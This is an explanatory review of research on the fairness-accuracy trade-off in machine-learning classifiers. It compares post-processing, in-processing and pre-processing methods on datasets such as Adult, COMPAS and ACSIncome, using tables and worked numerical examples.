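When a fair classifier is inaccurate, the cause may be the data or the model. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) separate the two with a Pareto frontier, the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach at each level of disparity with unlimited data and computing power. In their terms, aleatoric discrimination is the loss that remains even on the frontier, because it comes from the data distribution. Epistemic discrimination is the gap between an actual model and the frontier, which better modeling could remove.

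Suppose the frontier for some dataset is at 84% accuracy when the equalized odds difference is 0.05, and a bank's model with that disparity reaches 81%. A better model or a better fairness method could recover up to 3 percentage points. To exceed 84% at the same disparity, the bank would need different data, such as features that predict repayment better.

Nobody can check every possible classifier, so Wang and colleagues search over the error rates that some classifier could produce. They start with loose constraints on those rates and repeatedly add the constraint that the current best solution violates most. This gives an upper bound on the frontier, while any actual method gives a lower bound. On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, an in-processing method called Reduction and a post-processing method called FairProjection both came close to the upper bound when the base model was close to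 the best possible. Wang and colleagues infer that new methods could improve little on these results for the two datasets.

The experiment used the same records for training and testing to remove sampling error, so it shows only that the methods are nearly optimal when the distribution is known. A lender has to apply thresholds to new applicants, and the experiment doesn't measure how much worse the methods perform on new data.

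In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues erased 10%, 50% or 70% of the feature values for women in Adult and for Black defendants in COMPAS, and 10% for the other group in each dataset. They filled the gaps with each feature's most common value. As more values went missing, the frontier and Reduction's accuracy at a given disparity both fell. Equalized odds limits both groups to the performance possible on the group with worse data, so collecting better data for that group may help more than changing the algorithm.

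*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates the frontier from soft labels, which give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The Adult and COMPAS datasets record only the yes or no, so using them requires estimating the probabilities first, and any error in those estimates carries over to the frontier.

### Is equalized odds free?

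Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, calculate a frontier for one type of model at a time. As the constraint tightens, the frontier stays almost flat for equalized odds but falls noticeably for demographic parity. They conclude that enforcing equalized odds does not inherently reduce accuracy.

This is partly right, since a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups. But the flat curve is weak evidence about imperfect classifiers, because Chai and colleagues do not require that the available features could produce the true and false positive rates they consider. They allow any combination of rates that keeps overall accuracy at or below the unconstrained model's level, and each group's accuracy at or below the best that unconstrained training achieved for that group.

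In the linear program example, with its invented groups of 1,000 people, the base model was right for 75% of group A and 83% of group B, or 79% overall. A false positive rate of 0.09 and a true positive rate of 0.643 in both groups would satisfy all of Chai and colleagues' conditions and keep accuracy at exactly 79%, so the frontier would be flat. But A's scores cannot produce those rates, because even at a false positive rate of 0.10, A's true positive rate is only 0.50. The highest accuracy the scores allow under exact equalized odds is 75.5%.

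Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they left out the constraints that specify which error rates are achievable, their estimated frontier was close to 100% accuracy at every level of equalized odds. Chai and colleagues' cap lowers the curve to the base model's accuracy but leaves it flat, and it rules out any gain in accuracy by assumption. The curve is best read as an upper bound.

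Their own measurements show a loss of accuracy. The table gives the accuracy change, in percentage points, for G-STAR, an existing method that sets group-specific thresholds, and for Chai and colleagues' method, which retrains the last layer of a neural network. The remaining disparity was between 0.01 and 0.03 in every case.

| Dataset | Method | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
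| COMPAS (race) | Group-specific thresholds | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| COMPAS (race) | Last-layer retraining | −1.7 | −1.3 |
| Adult (sex) | Group-specific thresholds | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Adult (sex) | Last-layer retraining | −1.7 | −1.5 |

Equalized odds reduced accuracy at least as much as demographic parity in all four comparisons, the opposite of what we would expect from the two frontiers. The differences between the columns are small, given that the figures are averages of three runs with standard deviations of up to 1.3 points. Chai and colleagues also derive a formula for the accuracy loss at exact equalized odds, assuming that the model's raw outputs follow bell curves of equal width. The formula gives a loss of 1.3 points on COMPAS and 4.4 on Adult.

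If two groups have different base rates, a classifier that exactly satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds can't be more accurate than one that predicts the more common label for everyone. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Each group's share of positive predictions is an average of these two rates, weighted by the group's base rate. Demographic parity requires the shares to match, and with different base rates they can match only if the two rates are equal, which means that the predictions are unrelated to the labels. On Adult, predicting a low income for everyone is right 75.2% of the time, about 10 points below an ordinary model.

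### Accuracy and the total amount of unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe accuracy and fairness as complements, which sounds like the reverse of a trade-off. Their claim concerns a total across several kinds of unfairness. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of people with positive labels − A's share of people with negative labels)

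Miscalibration is the gap between groups in how often people with the same score have a positive label. Imbalance is the gap between groups in average score among people with the same label. Both are weighted sums that give a gap more weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between score and label. The last factor depends only on the data, so only better predictions can shrink the total.

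The identity also holds for a classifier that returns only decisions. In that case, miscalibration combines the gap in precision with the gap in the share of negative predictions that are wrong, and imbalance combines the gaps in true and false positive rates. One can check the identity on the 200 people used to introduce the measures, before and after the change to group B's threshold.

| | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
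|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.050 |
| Lower threshold for group B | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.050 |

The new threshold removed two thirds of the imbalance, and miscalibration rose by as much as the imbalance fell. A positive prediction is now right 73% of the time in group A but 56% of the time in group B, down from 64%. Part of the drop in imbalance comes from cancellation, because group B now has the higher true positive rate and the identity subtracts that gap from the remaining gap in false positive rates. Someone who objects to both gaps would not subtract one from the other.

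Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS with four types of model, adding features a few at a time. The total shrank as the models improved, as the algebra requires. They then applied fairness methods from the AIF360 and Fairlearn toolkits. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew as well. This second result is more informative than the first because the algebra alone does not determine how a given method affects the model's error.

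The identity is a good reason to improve the base model before adjusting it, but it gives no reason to expect accuracy to rise when a threshold moves. It does not cover demographic parity, and it measures accuracy by squared error, which can stay almost the same when the share of correct predictions changes. In the example with 200 people, the share of correct predictions fell by one percentage point while the mean squared error rose by less than 0.0001.

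## How often does accuracy fall with the standard methods?

Accuracy falls in about two out of three cases with the most widely used implementations. This figure comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues that covers pre-processing and in-processing as well as post-processing.

Chen and colleagues tested ten methods from the AIF360 toolkit and two from software engineering research. Some can target more than one measure, which brings the total to 17 settings. Seven of the settings are post-processing: reject option classification with three targets, calibrated equalized odds with three, and equalized odds post-processing. They tried the settings on eight tasks, each a dataset combined with one sensitive attribute: Adult and COMPAS with sex and with race, German Credit with sex and with age, Bank Marketing with age, and MEPS with race. For each task they trained seven types of base model,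 which were logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four small neural networks. One pre-processing method did not support two of the datasets, which left 938 combinations of setting, task and model. They ran each combination 50 times, each time with a new random split of 70% training data and 30% test data.

Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the 938 combinations, the highest share among the study's 11 performance measures. The lowest share was 42%, and the average was 53%.

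These shares don't measure how far accuracy fell, and a significant fall can be tiny. On Adult, each test set has about 13,600 people, and random variation in the split alone gives a model's accuracy a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 percentage points. With 50 runs on each side, a difference becomes significant at about 0.4 standard deviations, or little more than 0.1 points. On German Credit, where a test set has 300 people, the threshold is about 1 point. Chen and colleagues call a fall large if it reaches 0.8 standard deviations, which on Adult is only a quarter of a point. The other 34% of combinations include both rises in accuracy and falls too small to be significant, so accuracy did not necessarily rise in all of them.

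The share also depends on the base models. An earlier version of the paper, from July 2022, used only logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests, and found significant falls in 58% of combinations on average across its measures. The average dropped to 53% in the final version, which added the neural networks. The list of measures also changed slightly. The earlier version included AUC, which changed exactly as balanced accuracy did. This suggests that the software computed AUC from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores.

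### Accuracy and balanced accuracy rank the methods differently

The table gives the average rank of each post-processing setting among all 17 settings. A lower number means a smaller loss in the first two columns and less remaining disparity in the other three. Chen and colleagues call balanced accuracy "macro-recall", and the average odds difference is their version of the equalized odds difference.

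| Method and target | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Average odds difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option, demographic parity | 11 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Reject option, average odds | 10 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Reject option, equal opportunity | 11 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Calibrated equalized odds, false negatives | 6 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
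| Calibrated equalized odds, false positives | 8 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Calibrated equalized odds, weighted | 6 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Reject option classification does badly on accuracy but very well on balanced accuracy, where the version that targets equal opportunity has the best average rank of all 17 settings. When the AIF360 software chooses among the thresholds and bands that meet the fairness target, it maximizes balanced accuracy rather than accuracy, which probably explains the difference. On Adult, this pushes the threshold from 0.5 toward the base rate of about 0.25, so the model finds more of the actual positives but also makes many more false positives.

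Calibrated equalized odds has the best accuracy ranks of the post-processing methods, but it does little to improve fairness. The weighted version significantly reduced disparity in only 23% of scenarios (combinations of task, base model and disparity measure), the lowest share of all 17 settings. Of the seven post-processing settings, only equalized odds post-processing and reject option classification aimed at demographic parity did so in more than half of scenarios.

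Equalized odds post-processing has mediocre ranks on both performance measures, and it is one of the three settings that most often lowered performance significantly across all 11 measures. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the method not considering performance, but Hardt and colleagues' method does maximize accuracy within the equalized odds constraint. A more likely cause is that the AIF360 software uses their cruder version, which uses only the base model's decisions and not its scores.

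### How large are the losses?

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the accuracy changes, which ranks do not show, for two of the post-processing methods on Adult, COMPAS and the Taiwanese credit-card data. The figures are averages over four types of base model and three random splits. The table shows four of the paper's six tasks, with changes in percentage points. "EO" stands for equalized odds post-processing and "RO" for reject option classification.

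| Task | Accuracy change, EO | Accuracy change, RO | Balanced accuracy change, EO | Balanced accuracy change, RO | Average odds difference: base model, EO, RO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | −2.3 | −7.3 | −2.9 | +1.3 | 0.086, 0.026, 0.118 |
| COMPAS, sex | −3.7 | +0.1 | −4.8 | +0.2 | 0.259, 0.028, 0.046 |
| COMPAS, race | −4.1 | −0.8 | −4.6 | 0.0 | 0.257, 0.030, 0.048 |
| Credit card, sex | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.5 | +6.1 | 0.018, 0.014, 0.017 |

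Equalized odds post-processing lowered accuracy on all six tasks. On the two tasks not in the table, accuracy fell by 0.8 points (Adult, race) and 0.9 points (credit card, age).

Reject option classification lost a lot of accuracy on Adult and the credit-card data, but almost none on COMPAS. This is expected of software that maximizes balanced accuracy. In COMPAS the two labels are almost equally common, so the threshold that is best for balanced accuracy is close to the one that is best for accuracy. In the other two datasets one label is much rarer, and the two thresholds are far apart. For example, when sex was the protected attribute in the credit-card data, accuracy fell by 2.6 points even though the base model had almost no disparity to remove.

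On COMPAS, much of the accuracy lost with equalized odds post-processing was avoidable. Equalized odds post-processing lowered accuracy by about 4 points, while reject option classification lowered it by less than 1 and removed nearly as much of the average odds difference. With three splits and about 1,200 people in each test set, the small changes from reject option classification could be due to chance, but the gap of more than 3 points between the methods is less likely to be.

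Li and colleagues mainly set out to compare such methods with prompting a large language model, which is given 16 labeled examples and then classifies a new person. The eight conventional methods they tested had 11.1 per cent higher accuracy on average (about 8 percentage points) than eight prompting methods with GPT-4o-mini, and smaller disparities. The conclusion was the same on the Adult dataset with GPT-5 and three other models from 2025. None of these models is current, and prompting replaces the base model instead of adjusting its outputs, so the comparison has little bearing on post-processing.

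### Fairea, a minimum standard for a trade-off

Losing 2 points of accuracy may be worthwhile if it removes most of a disparity, and a waste if it removes hardly any. Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a baseline called Fairea to tell these cases apart. It shows how much accuracy one would lose by reducing the disparity in a deliberately crude way:

1. Take the base model's predictions and choose 10% of them at random.
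2. Overwrite these with the more common label in the dataset.
3. Measure accuracy and disparity again.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, up to 100%.

At 100%, everyone gets the same prediction, so the disparity is zero and accuracy equals the share of the more common label. Any method worth using should be more accurate than this at the same disparity.

For accuracy, the baseline is a straight line. If a share *m* of the predictions is random overwriting, then on average:

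accuracy = (1 − *m*) × base model's accuracy + *m* × share of the more common label

disparity = (1 − *m*) × base model's disparity

In the earlier example of 200 people, the base model had 80.5% accuracy and a demographic parity difference of 0.33, and 65% of the labels were negative. The baseline, overwriting a random 30% of the predictions with the negative label, would cut the difference to 0.23 and accuracy to 75.9%. Lowering group B's threshold reached the same difference with 79.5% accuracy, so it clearly beats the baseline.

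The Fairea code package also includes overwriting with random labels and with the less common label. Both lose more accuracy for the same reduction in disparity, so overwriting with the more common label is the strictest standard of the three.

Comparing a method with the base model and with this line puts it in one of five regions.

| Region | Disparity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Falls | Rises |
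| Good trade-off | Falls | Falls, but stays above the line |
| Poor trade-off | Falls | Falls below the line |
| Inverted trade-off | Rises | Rises |
| Lose-lose | Rises | Falls |

Chen and colleagues placed each run in one of these regions for 15 pairs of a disparity measure and a performance measure. The five performance measures include accuracy and balanced accuracy. The weighted version of calibrated equalized odds had the worst results of all 17 settings. It was worse than the base model on both measures (lose-lose) in 68% of cases and reached a win-win or good trade-off in only 13%. Reweighing, a pre-processing method that gives some training records more weight, had the best results, with a win-win or good trade-off in 77% of cases and a lose-lose result in 12%.

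Over all 17 settings, 25% of cases were lose-lose. Chance could produce a similar number, though Chen and colleagues treat it as a warning about the methods. They compared each run with the average of 50 base models, and individual runs vary around that average. Even a method that changed nothing would have below-average accuracy in about half of runs and above-average disparity in about half. If the two vary independently, about a quarter of cases would be lose-lose and about a quarter win-win. Reweighing's 27% of win-win cases is therefore weak evidence that it improves both accuracy and fairness. The 68% for weighted calibrated equalized odds is much too high to be due to chance.

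### The target matters as much as the method

Results for reject option classification can be excellent or poor, depending on whether a study measures the disparity the method was meant to reduce. The table shows how often disparity and accuracy both got worse.

| Target of reject option classification | Demographic parity difference and accuracy both worse | Average odds difference and accuracy both worse |
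|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1.3% | 22.6% |
| Average odds | 32.0% | 17.3% |

Targeting demographic parity almost never worsened both accuracy and the demographic parity difference, but the same runs often worsened both accuracy and average odds. Targeting average odds was less reliable even on its own measure, worsening both accuracy and average odds in 17.3% of cases.

In Li and colleagues' results for the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, reject option classification cut the demographic parity difference from 0.181 to 0.036 but raised the equal opportunity difference from 0.096 to 0.157. High incomes are much more common among men in this dataset, so giving women positive predictions almost as often as men means accepting a larger share of high-income women. The gap in true positive rates probably reversed, but the published figures are absolute values and do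 not show its direction.

Few settings did much to reduce the error-rate gap, which is the difference between groups in how often the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues found a significant reduction in only 24% of combinations, compared with 59% for the demographic parity difference, 52% for the equal opportunity difference and 50% for the average odds difference. The error-rate gap tended to move in the opposite direction to the other three measures.

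### Results by task and sensitive attribute

The result can depend on the sensitive attribute even when the records are the same. On Adult, 15% of cases were poor trade-offs for sex and 8% for race. Those percentages cover all 17 settings, but in Li and colleagues' results for equalized odds post-processing, the loss was also larger for sex (2.3 points) than for race (0.8 points). Their base models had a demographic parity difference of 0.181 between the sexes and 0.098 between racial groups, so there was less disparity to correct between racial groups.

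Among the datasets, COMPAS had the best trade-offs and Bank Marketing the worst. Chen and colleagues attribute this to class balance, arguing that balanced data are easier to classify. In COMPAS, 54.5% of people have the more common label, compared with 87.3% in their version of Bank Marketing. (The paper's text gives 82.8% for Bank Marketing, but its table lists that figure for MEPS.) This argument is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' tests, where the base models were about 65% accurate on COMPAS and 85% on Adult.

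Part of the difference may come from the Fairea baseline. On COMPAS, giving everyone the same prediction lowers accuracy from about 65% to 54.5%, so a method can lose up to 10 points while removing the whole disparity and still count as a good trade-off. On Bank Marketing, a base model with 90% accuracy could lose only 2.7 points before falling below the baseline. A loss of 4 points could therefore count as a good trade-off on COMPAS but a poor one on Bank Marketing. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because giving everyone the same prediction always yields 50%.

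Chen and colleagues also counted how often each setting had the best trade-off, allowing ties. The results for four of the seven post-processing settings are below. One of the three not shown, reject option classification for equal opportunity, did about as well as the average odds version on German Credit and MEPS.

| Task | Reject option, demographic parity | Reject option, average odds | Calibrated equalized odds, false negatives | Equalized odds post-processing |
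|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 6% | 20% | 3% | 13% |
| Adult, race | 17% | 15% | 0% | 4% |
| COMPAS, sex | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| COMPAS, race | 3% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| German Credit, sex | 36% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| German Credit, age | 28% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 17% | 5% | 57% | 15% |
| MEPS, race | 24% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks | 17% | 23% | 7% | 4% |

Calibrated equalized odds for false negatives was the best of all 17 settings on Bank Marketing but almost useless on the other datasets. Reject option classification for average odds came third overall, behind one pre-processing method (27%) and one that combines pre-processing with in-processing (30%). It led on MEPS but rarely won on COMPAS, where other methods did better. Its strong results on German Credit with sex deserve little weight, because nobody can recover the applicants' sex from that file. These counts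 also favor reject option classification somewhat, because only one of the five performance measures behind them is accuracy.

The type of base model also mattered, with good trade-offs in 39% of cases for logistic regression but only 27% for random forests. A method's success on one dataset with one model therefore does not reliably predict how it will do on another.

### A 2026 benchmark that ranks post-processing best

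*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) reaches a much more favorable conclusion about post-processing. It studies base models trained on private synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate a real dataset. The software that generates them adds random noise so that no single person's record has much influence on the result. The benchmark covers Adult, COMPAS, ACSIncome for Utah and one fully artificial dataset, with three types of base model, 12 privacy levels and 20 repetitions. All the accuracy and disparity figures come from real test records, or from held-out records for the artificial dataset.

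Post-processing beat pre-processing in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons and in-processing in 79.2%. The comparisons use a score that combines performance and disparity, where lower is better:

score = √(0.5 × (1 − performance)² + 0.5 × disparity²)

The score combines performance, which is either accuracy or F1, with disparity, which is either the demographic parity difference or the equal opportunity difference. A method can therefore lose a lot of accuracy and still improve its score. In Li and colleagues' results for reject option classification on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 77.6% and the demographic parity difference fell from 0.181 to 0.036. The score would improve from 0.167 to 0.160, but Chen and colleagues would count the same result as a fall in accuracy.

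The two studies also include different methods. For each comparison, Angelozzi and Arcolezi used the better result from reject option classification and equalized odds post-processing. They left out calibrated equalized odds, which accounts for three of Chen and colleagues' seven post-processing settings, including the worst one. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested that method separately and found it less consistent than the other two, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' results. Using the better result each time also makes post-processing look better than it would if a user chose one method in advance, although the other two categories had the same advantage.

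Post-processing may also have an advantage with private synthetic data because it corrects finished predictions, while pre-processing and in-processing have to learn a correction from noisy records. In their main experiment, Angelozzi and Arcolezi also tuned the post-processing methods on separate real records. When they tuned on private synthetic records instead, reject option classification and equalized odds post-processing still had the best trade-offs overall.

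On accuracy alone, the benchmark is consistent with Chen and colleagues' findings. Angelozzi and Arcolezi report that reject option classification often lowers accuracy or F1, and on the artificial dataset performance fell by single-digit to low double-digit percentage points. With logistic regression on Adult, several methods lowered accuracy but raised the true positive rate, and most of the apparent loss disappeared when performance was measured by F1 instead.

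The benchmark also found that the fairness methods often failed to narrow the gap in accuracy between groups. Compared with models trained on private data without any correction, the methods reduced the equal opportunity difference by 0.119 on average and the demographic parity difference by 0.088. The accuracy gap grew by 0.020, and it shrank in only 40% of comparisons.

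## How small is the loss when thresholds are set well?

Post-processing may lower accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point if it uses the model's scores and leaves a small gap between the groups' error rates. In an example Cruz and Hardt presented at a 2024 conference, the base model had an accuracy of 80.1% and an equalized odds difference of 0.44. Using their linear program with slack to cut the difference to 0.05 lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while removing it entirely lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

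Social Foundations' *Achieving equalized odds on real-world ACS data (ACSIncome)*, a worked example that accompanies their software, shows a similarly small loss. It post-processes a random forest for four racial groups (white, Black, Asian and other) and measures the results on separate test data.

| Example | Slack | Accuracy | Accuracy change (points) | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
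| Conference example | No constraint | 80.1% | – | 0.44 |
| Conference example | 0.05 | 79.9% | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| Conference example | 0 | 77.6% | −2.5 | 0 |
| Random forest on ACSIncome | No constraint | 80.21% | – | 0.355 |
| Random forest on ACSIncome | 0.05 | 79.90% | −0.31 | 0.081 |

Loosening a constraint can't lower the best achievable accuracy, so a slack of 0.10 would cost at most 0.2 points in the conference example.

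The random forest met its target of 0.05 on the validation data used to set the thresholds but missed it on the test data. The smallest group had 12,570 people in the validation data, and error rates estimated from a group that size shift somewhat on new people. An organization that must stay below 0.05 would have to set a lower target and accept a larger loss of accuracy.

Group sizes also help keep the overall loss small. About 81% of the people in this example are white. If their accuracy had stayed the same, a fall of 0.31 points overall would mean an average fall of 1.6 points in the other three groups.

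### Unequal comparisons, and how to undo them

Cruz and Hardt dispute the common assumption that post-processing loses more accuracy than training a model to be fair. They argue that two frequent errors made post-processing look worse than it is. First, studies usually required exact equality from post-processing, because popular software had no option to relax it, but allowed other methods to leave some disparity. Second, studies compared methods that started from different base models, so another method could outperform post-processing simply because its base model was better.

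Their remedy is "unprocessing", which recovers an unconstrained model from one trained to be fair:

1. Keep the fairness-trained model's scores and discard its decision threshold.
2. On validation data, give each group the threshold that maximizes accuracy, ignoring disparity.
3. Compare the resulting accuracy with that of other unconstrained models, to see which model has the better scores.
4. Post-process the scores with a slack equal to the fairness-trained model's original disparity, and compare accuracy at that level.

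For example, suppose a study trains a model based on decision trees to be fair, reaching 77.5% accuracy with an equalized odds difference of 0.05, and compares it with a post-processed logistic regression. This invented example illustrates how the apparent advantage of fair training could disappear.

| What is post-processed | Slack | Accuracy | Apparent advantage of fair training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
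| Logistic regression | 0 | 74.0% | 3.5 |
| Logistic regression | 0.05 | 76.0% | 1.5 |
| The fairness-trained model's own scores | 0.05 | 77.6% | −0.1 |

If a fairness-trained model makes its decisions by applying a threshold to its scores, post-processing that model can do at least as well at the same level of disparity on the data used to set the thresholds, because the model's original threshold is one of the options. But a single model chosen only for its accuracy may not be the best starting point at every level of disparity, as examples from Woodworth and colleagues show.

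### The test on 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models in each of 11 scenarios: the five ACS tasks with four racial groups, the same five tasks with two groups, and MEPS with three. The six datasets have between 49,000 and 2.3 million records.

The 1,000 models came from 20 algorithms, each with 50 randomly chosen settings. Four were ordinary algorithms: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. The other 16 added a fairness method, either pre-processing or in-processing.

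On the ACS tasks, Cruz and Hardt used 60% of the data for training and 20% each for validation and testing. For MEPS, they trained and validated on two survey panels and tested on a third. In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation data and picked the most accurate one, regardless of its disparity. They then post-processed this model with slack from 0 to its own disparity, in steps of 0.01.

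On the test data, the post-processed model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity in all 11 scenarios, within 95% confidence intervals. The comparison slightly favored the other models, because Cruz and Hardt chose the post-processed model before seeing any test results but compared it with the test results of every other model, including any that did well by luck.

The strongest alternatives were two in-processing methods, FairGBM and exponentiated gradient. FairGBM is a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints. Exponentiated gradient retrains a model many times with different weights on the records, and it took about ten times as long as ordinary gradient boosting. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds. The two pre-processing methods had poor trade-offs on every dataset.

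### Why some fairness-trained models were more accurate

Some of the fairness-trained models had higher test accuracy than any ordinary gradient boosting model. On three of the five ACS tasks with four racial groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing also came from a fairness method. So the model Cruz and Hardt post-processed was not always one a developer would get from ordinary training.

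They suggest that extra computing power may be one reason, since a method that trains many models and combines them can predict better than a single model, whether or not it aims at fairness. They also cite research suggesting that fairness constraints can help a model learn about small subgroups when labels are noisy, or cope better with changes in the data. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

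Chance could also explain why the most accurate model was fairness-trained on three of the five tasks. Gradient boosting produced the most accurate model on all five, and 250 of the 300 gradient boosting models in each scenario used a fairness method. If all 300 were equally good, a fairness-trained model would be the most accurate five times out of six, so three out of five is no evidence that fairness training improves scores. On ACSIncome, models trained with the two strongest fairness methods had about the same accuracy and disparity as ordinary models after unprocessing, which suggests that their scores were similar.

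### Four racial groups or two

Many studies of fairness methods compare only two groups, which makes the problem easier. When Cruz and Hardt restricted the data to white and Black people, the equalized odds difference of the most accurate ACSIncome model was 0.16, compared with 0.38 for four groups. With four groups, one group with unusual error rates is enough to make this difference large.

On the other four ACS tasks, the most accurate two-group model had a difference below 0.1 before any post-processing. On the mobility and employment tasks, it was below 0.01. Post-processing with a slack of 0.05 would have no effect on those two tasks, so they provide little evidence about how much accuracy is lost by reducing disparity. Cruz and Hardt advise against using them with two groups to compare fairness methods.

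### How far the result reaches

The finding covers tabular data and equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt did not test images, text or demographic parity, and they could include only methods with usable public software.

Cruz and Hardt's explanation is that good models for tabular data already produce scores close to the true probabilities, and post-processing such scores is close to optimal in theory. Scores are less likely to be this accurate when there is little training data. MEPS was by far the smallest dataset in the study, with 23,380 training records, and its confidence intervals were wide enough to hide modest differences between methods. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because of their known defects, so the study doesn't establish whether the result holds for datasets with only a few thousand records.

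A weak base model is a problem even when post-processing is the best way to adjust it. In the invented comparison above, logistic regression scored 1.5 points lower than the better model with the same slack.

### When the number of places is fixed

Many public programs can help only a fixed number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested group-specific thresholds in four such settings. Three came from projects with public agencies. The fourth, a crowdfunding program, was hypothetical but used real data.

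| Setting | Positive label | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Booked into jail within a year | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Neighborhood income |
| Student support, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 25% | 10,000 | Age relative to grade |
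| School crowdfunding, United States | Project not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

They equalized recall (the true positive rate), which here is the share of people in need whom the program reaches. They judged performance by precision, the share of people selected who have a positive label.

To divide the places, Rodolfa and colleagues rank the people within each group by score. They move down all the rankings together, keeping recall equal across groups, until the places run out, which gives the number of places for each group. They then apply those numbers to a later set of people, so the test includes some of the changes a real program would face over time.

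Before the adjustment, recall was 50% to 250% higher for the favored group, depending on the setting. The adjustment greatly reduced these gaps and changed precision by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four settings. None of these precision changes was statistically significant. That alone is weak evidence, because each setting had only five to ten test periods, but the changes were also small. In a separate test of many models for the mental health program, precision fell by 0.06 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points.

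Losing 1 percentage point of precision would reduce accuracy by even less. El Salvador's program selects 10,000 students from about 300,000. If precision fell by 1 point, 100 students who needed support would lose their places to 100 who did not. Those 200 additional errors would lower accuracy by 0.07 percentage points.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss may stay small because places are scarce. When there are few places, the cut-off is high and many people near it have a positive label, so a place moved from one group to another is likely to go to someone in need. To gain 12 true positives, a group needs about 20 more places if 60% of people near the cut-off have a positive label, but about 60 more if only 20% do.

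Scarcity also limits the absolute gap in recall. About 75,000 of the 300,000 students in El Salvador drop out. The model's precision was roughly twice the base rate, so a list of 10,000 students includes about 5,000 who drop out, a recall of about 7%. Even if one group's recall is several times another's, the gap may be only a few percentage points, and closing it affects a small share of all students.

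When a program selects a fixed number of people, adjusting the groups' cut-offs replaces some people with others. If someone with a 50% chance of a positive label replaces someone with a 52% chance, the program loses only 0.02 true positives on average. The loss grows as the cut-offs move further apart.

Rodolfa and colleagues did not test these explanations directly, but they did vary the number of places in the mental health program. Precision was nearly the same with and without the adjustment at every program size they tried. This supports the finding that the loss is small, but does not indicate that scarcity was the cause.

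Their results also agree with Cruz and Hardt's advice to start with the most accurate model. Choosing a model by precision and then adjusting its thresholds worked as well as considering disparity when choosing the model. Picking a different model for each group was no more precise, and it was less reliable at equalizing recall for small groups.

### Four constraints at once

The loss may not be small when an organization wants several kinds of fairness at once. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) required four rates to be equal across groups, with a slack of 0.05 for each: the share of positive predictions, the true positive rate, the false positive rate and precision. They averaged the results over 50 random splits.

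The table compares their method with single-criterion post-processing, using the method from *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*. The last row shows the best result that post-processing could reach with access to the test labels.

| Constraint | Accuracy, COMPAS | Accuracy, ACSIncome | Precision gap, COMPAS | Precision gap, ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 79% | 0.07 | 0.23 |
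| Demographic parity | 67% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Equalized odds | 67% | 78% | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| All four | 61% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| All four, chosen with the test labels | 62% | 69% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Enforcing a single criterion lowered accuracy by about 1 point, but it widened the gap in precision because the groups' base rates differ. In the earlier linear program example, exact equalized odds gave both groups the same true and false positive rates. But a positive prediction was right 84% of the time in A, where 60% of people had a positive label, and 60% of the time in B, where 30% did. Closing this gap while keeping the error rates equal requires much less useful predictions.

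On ACSIncome, predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 63% of the time. The base model was 16 points more accurate, and the four constraints removed 10 of those points. Even the version with access to the test labels lost that much, so a better search for thresholds would not have helped. A more accurate base model might help, since the limit applies only to post-processing this model.

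Accuracy fell even more when Jiang and Dobriban required groups to have similar true positive rates, precision, and error rates among negative predictions, with a slack of 0.10 for each. On ACSIncome, accuracy dropped from 78% to 57%, and the gap in false positive rates, which they had not constrained, rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

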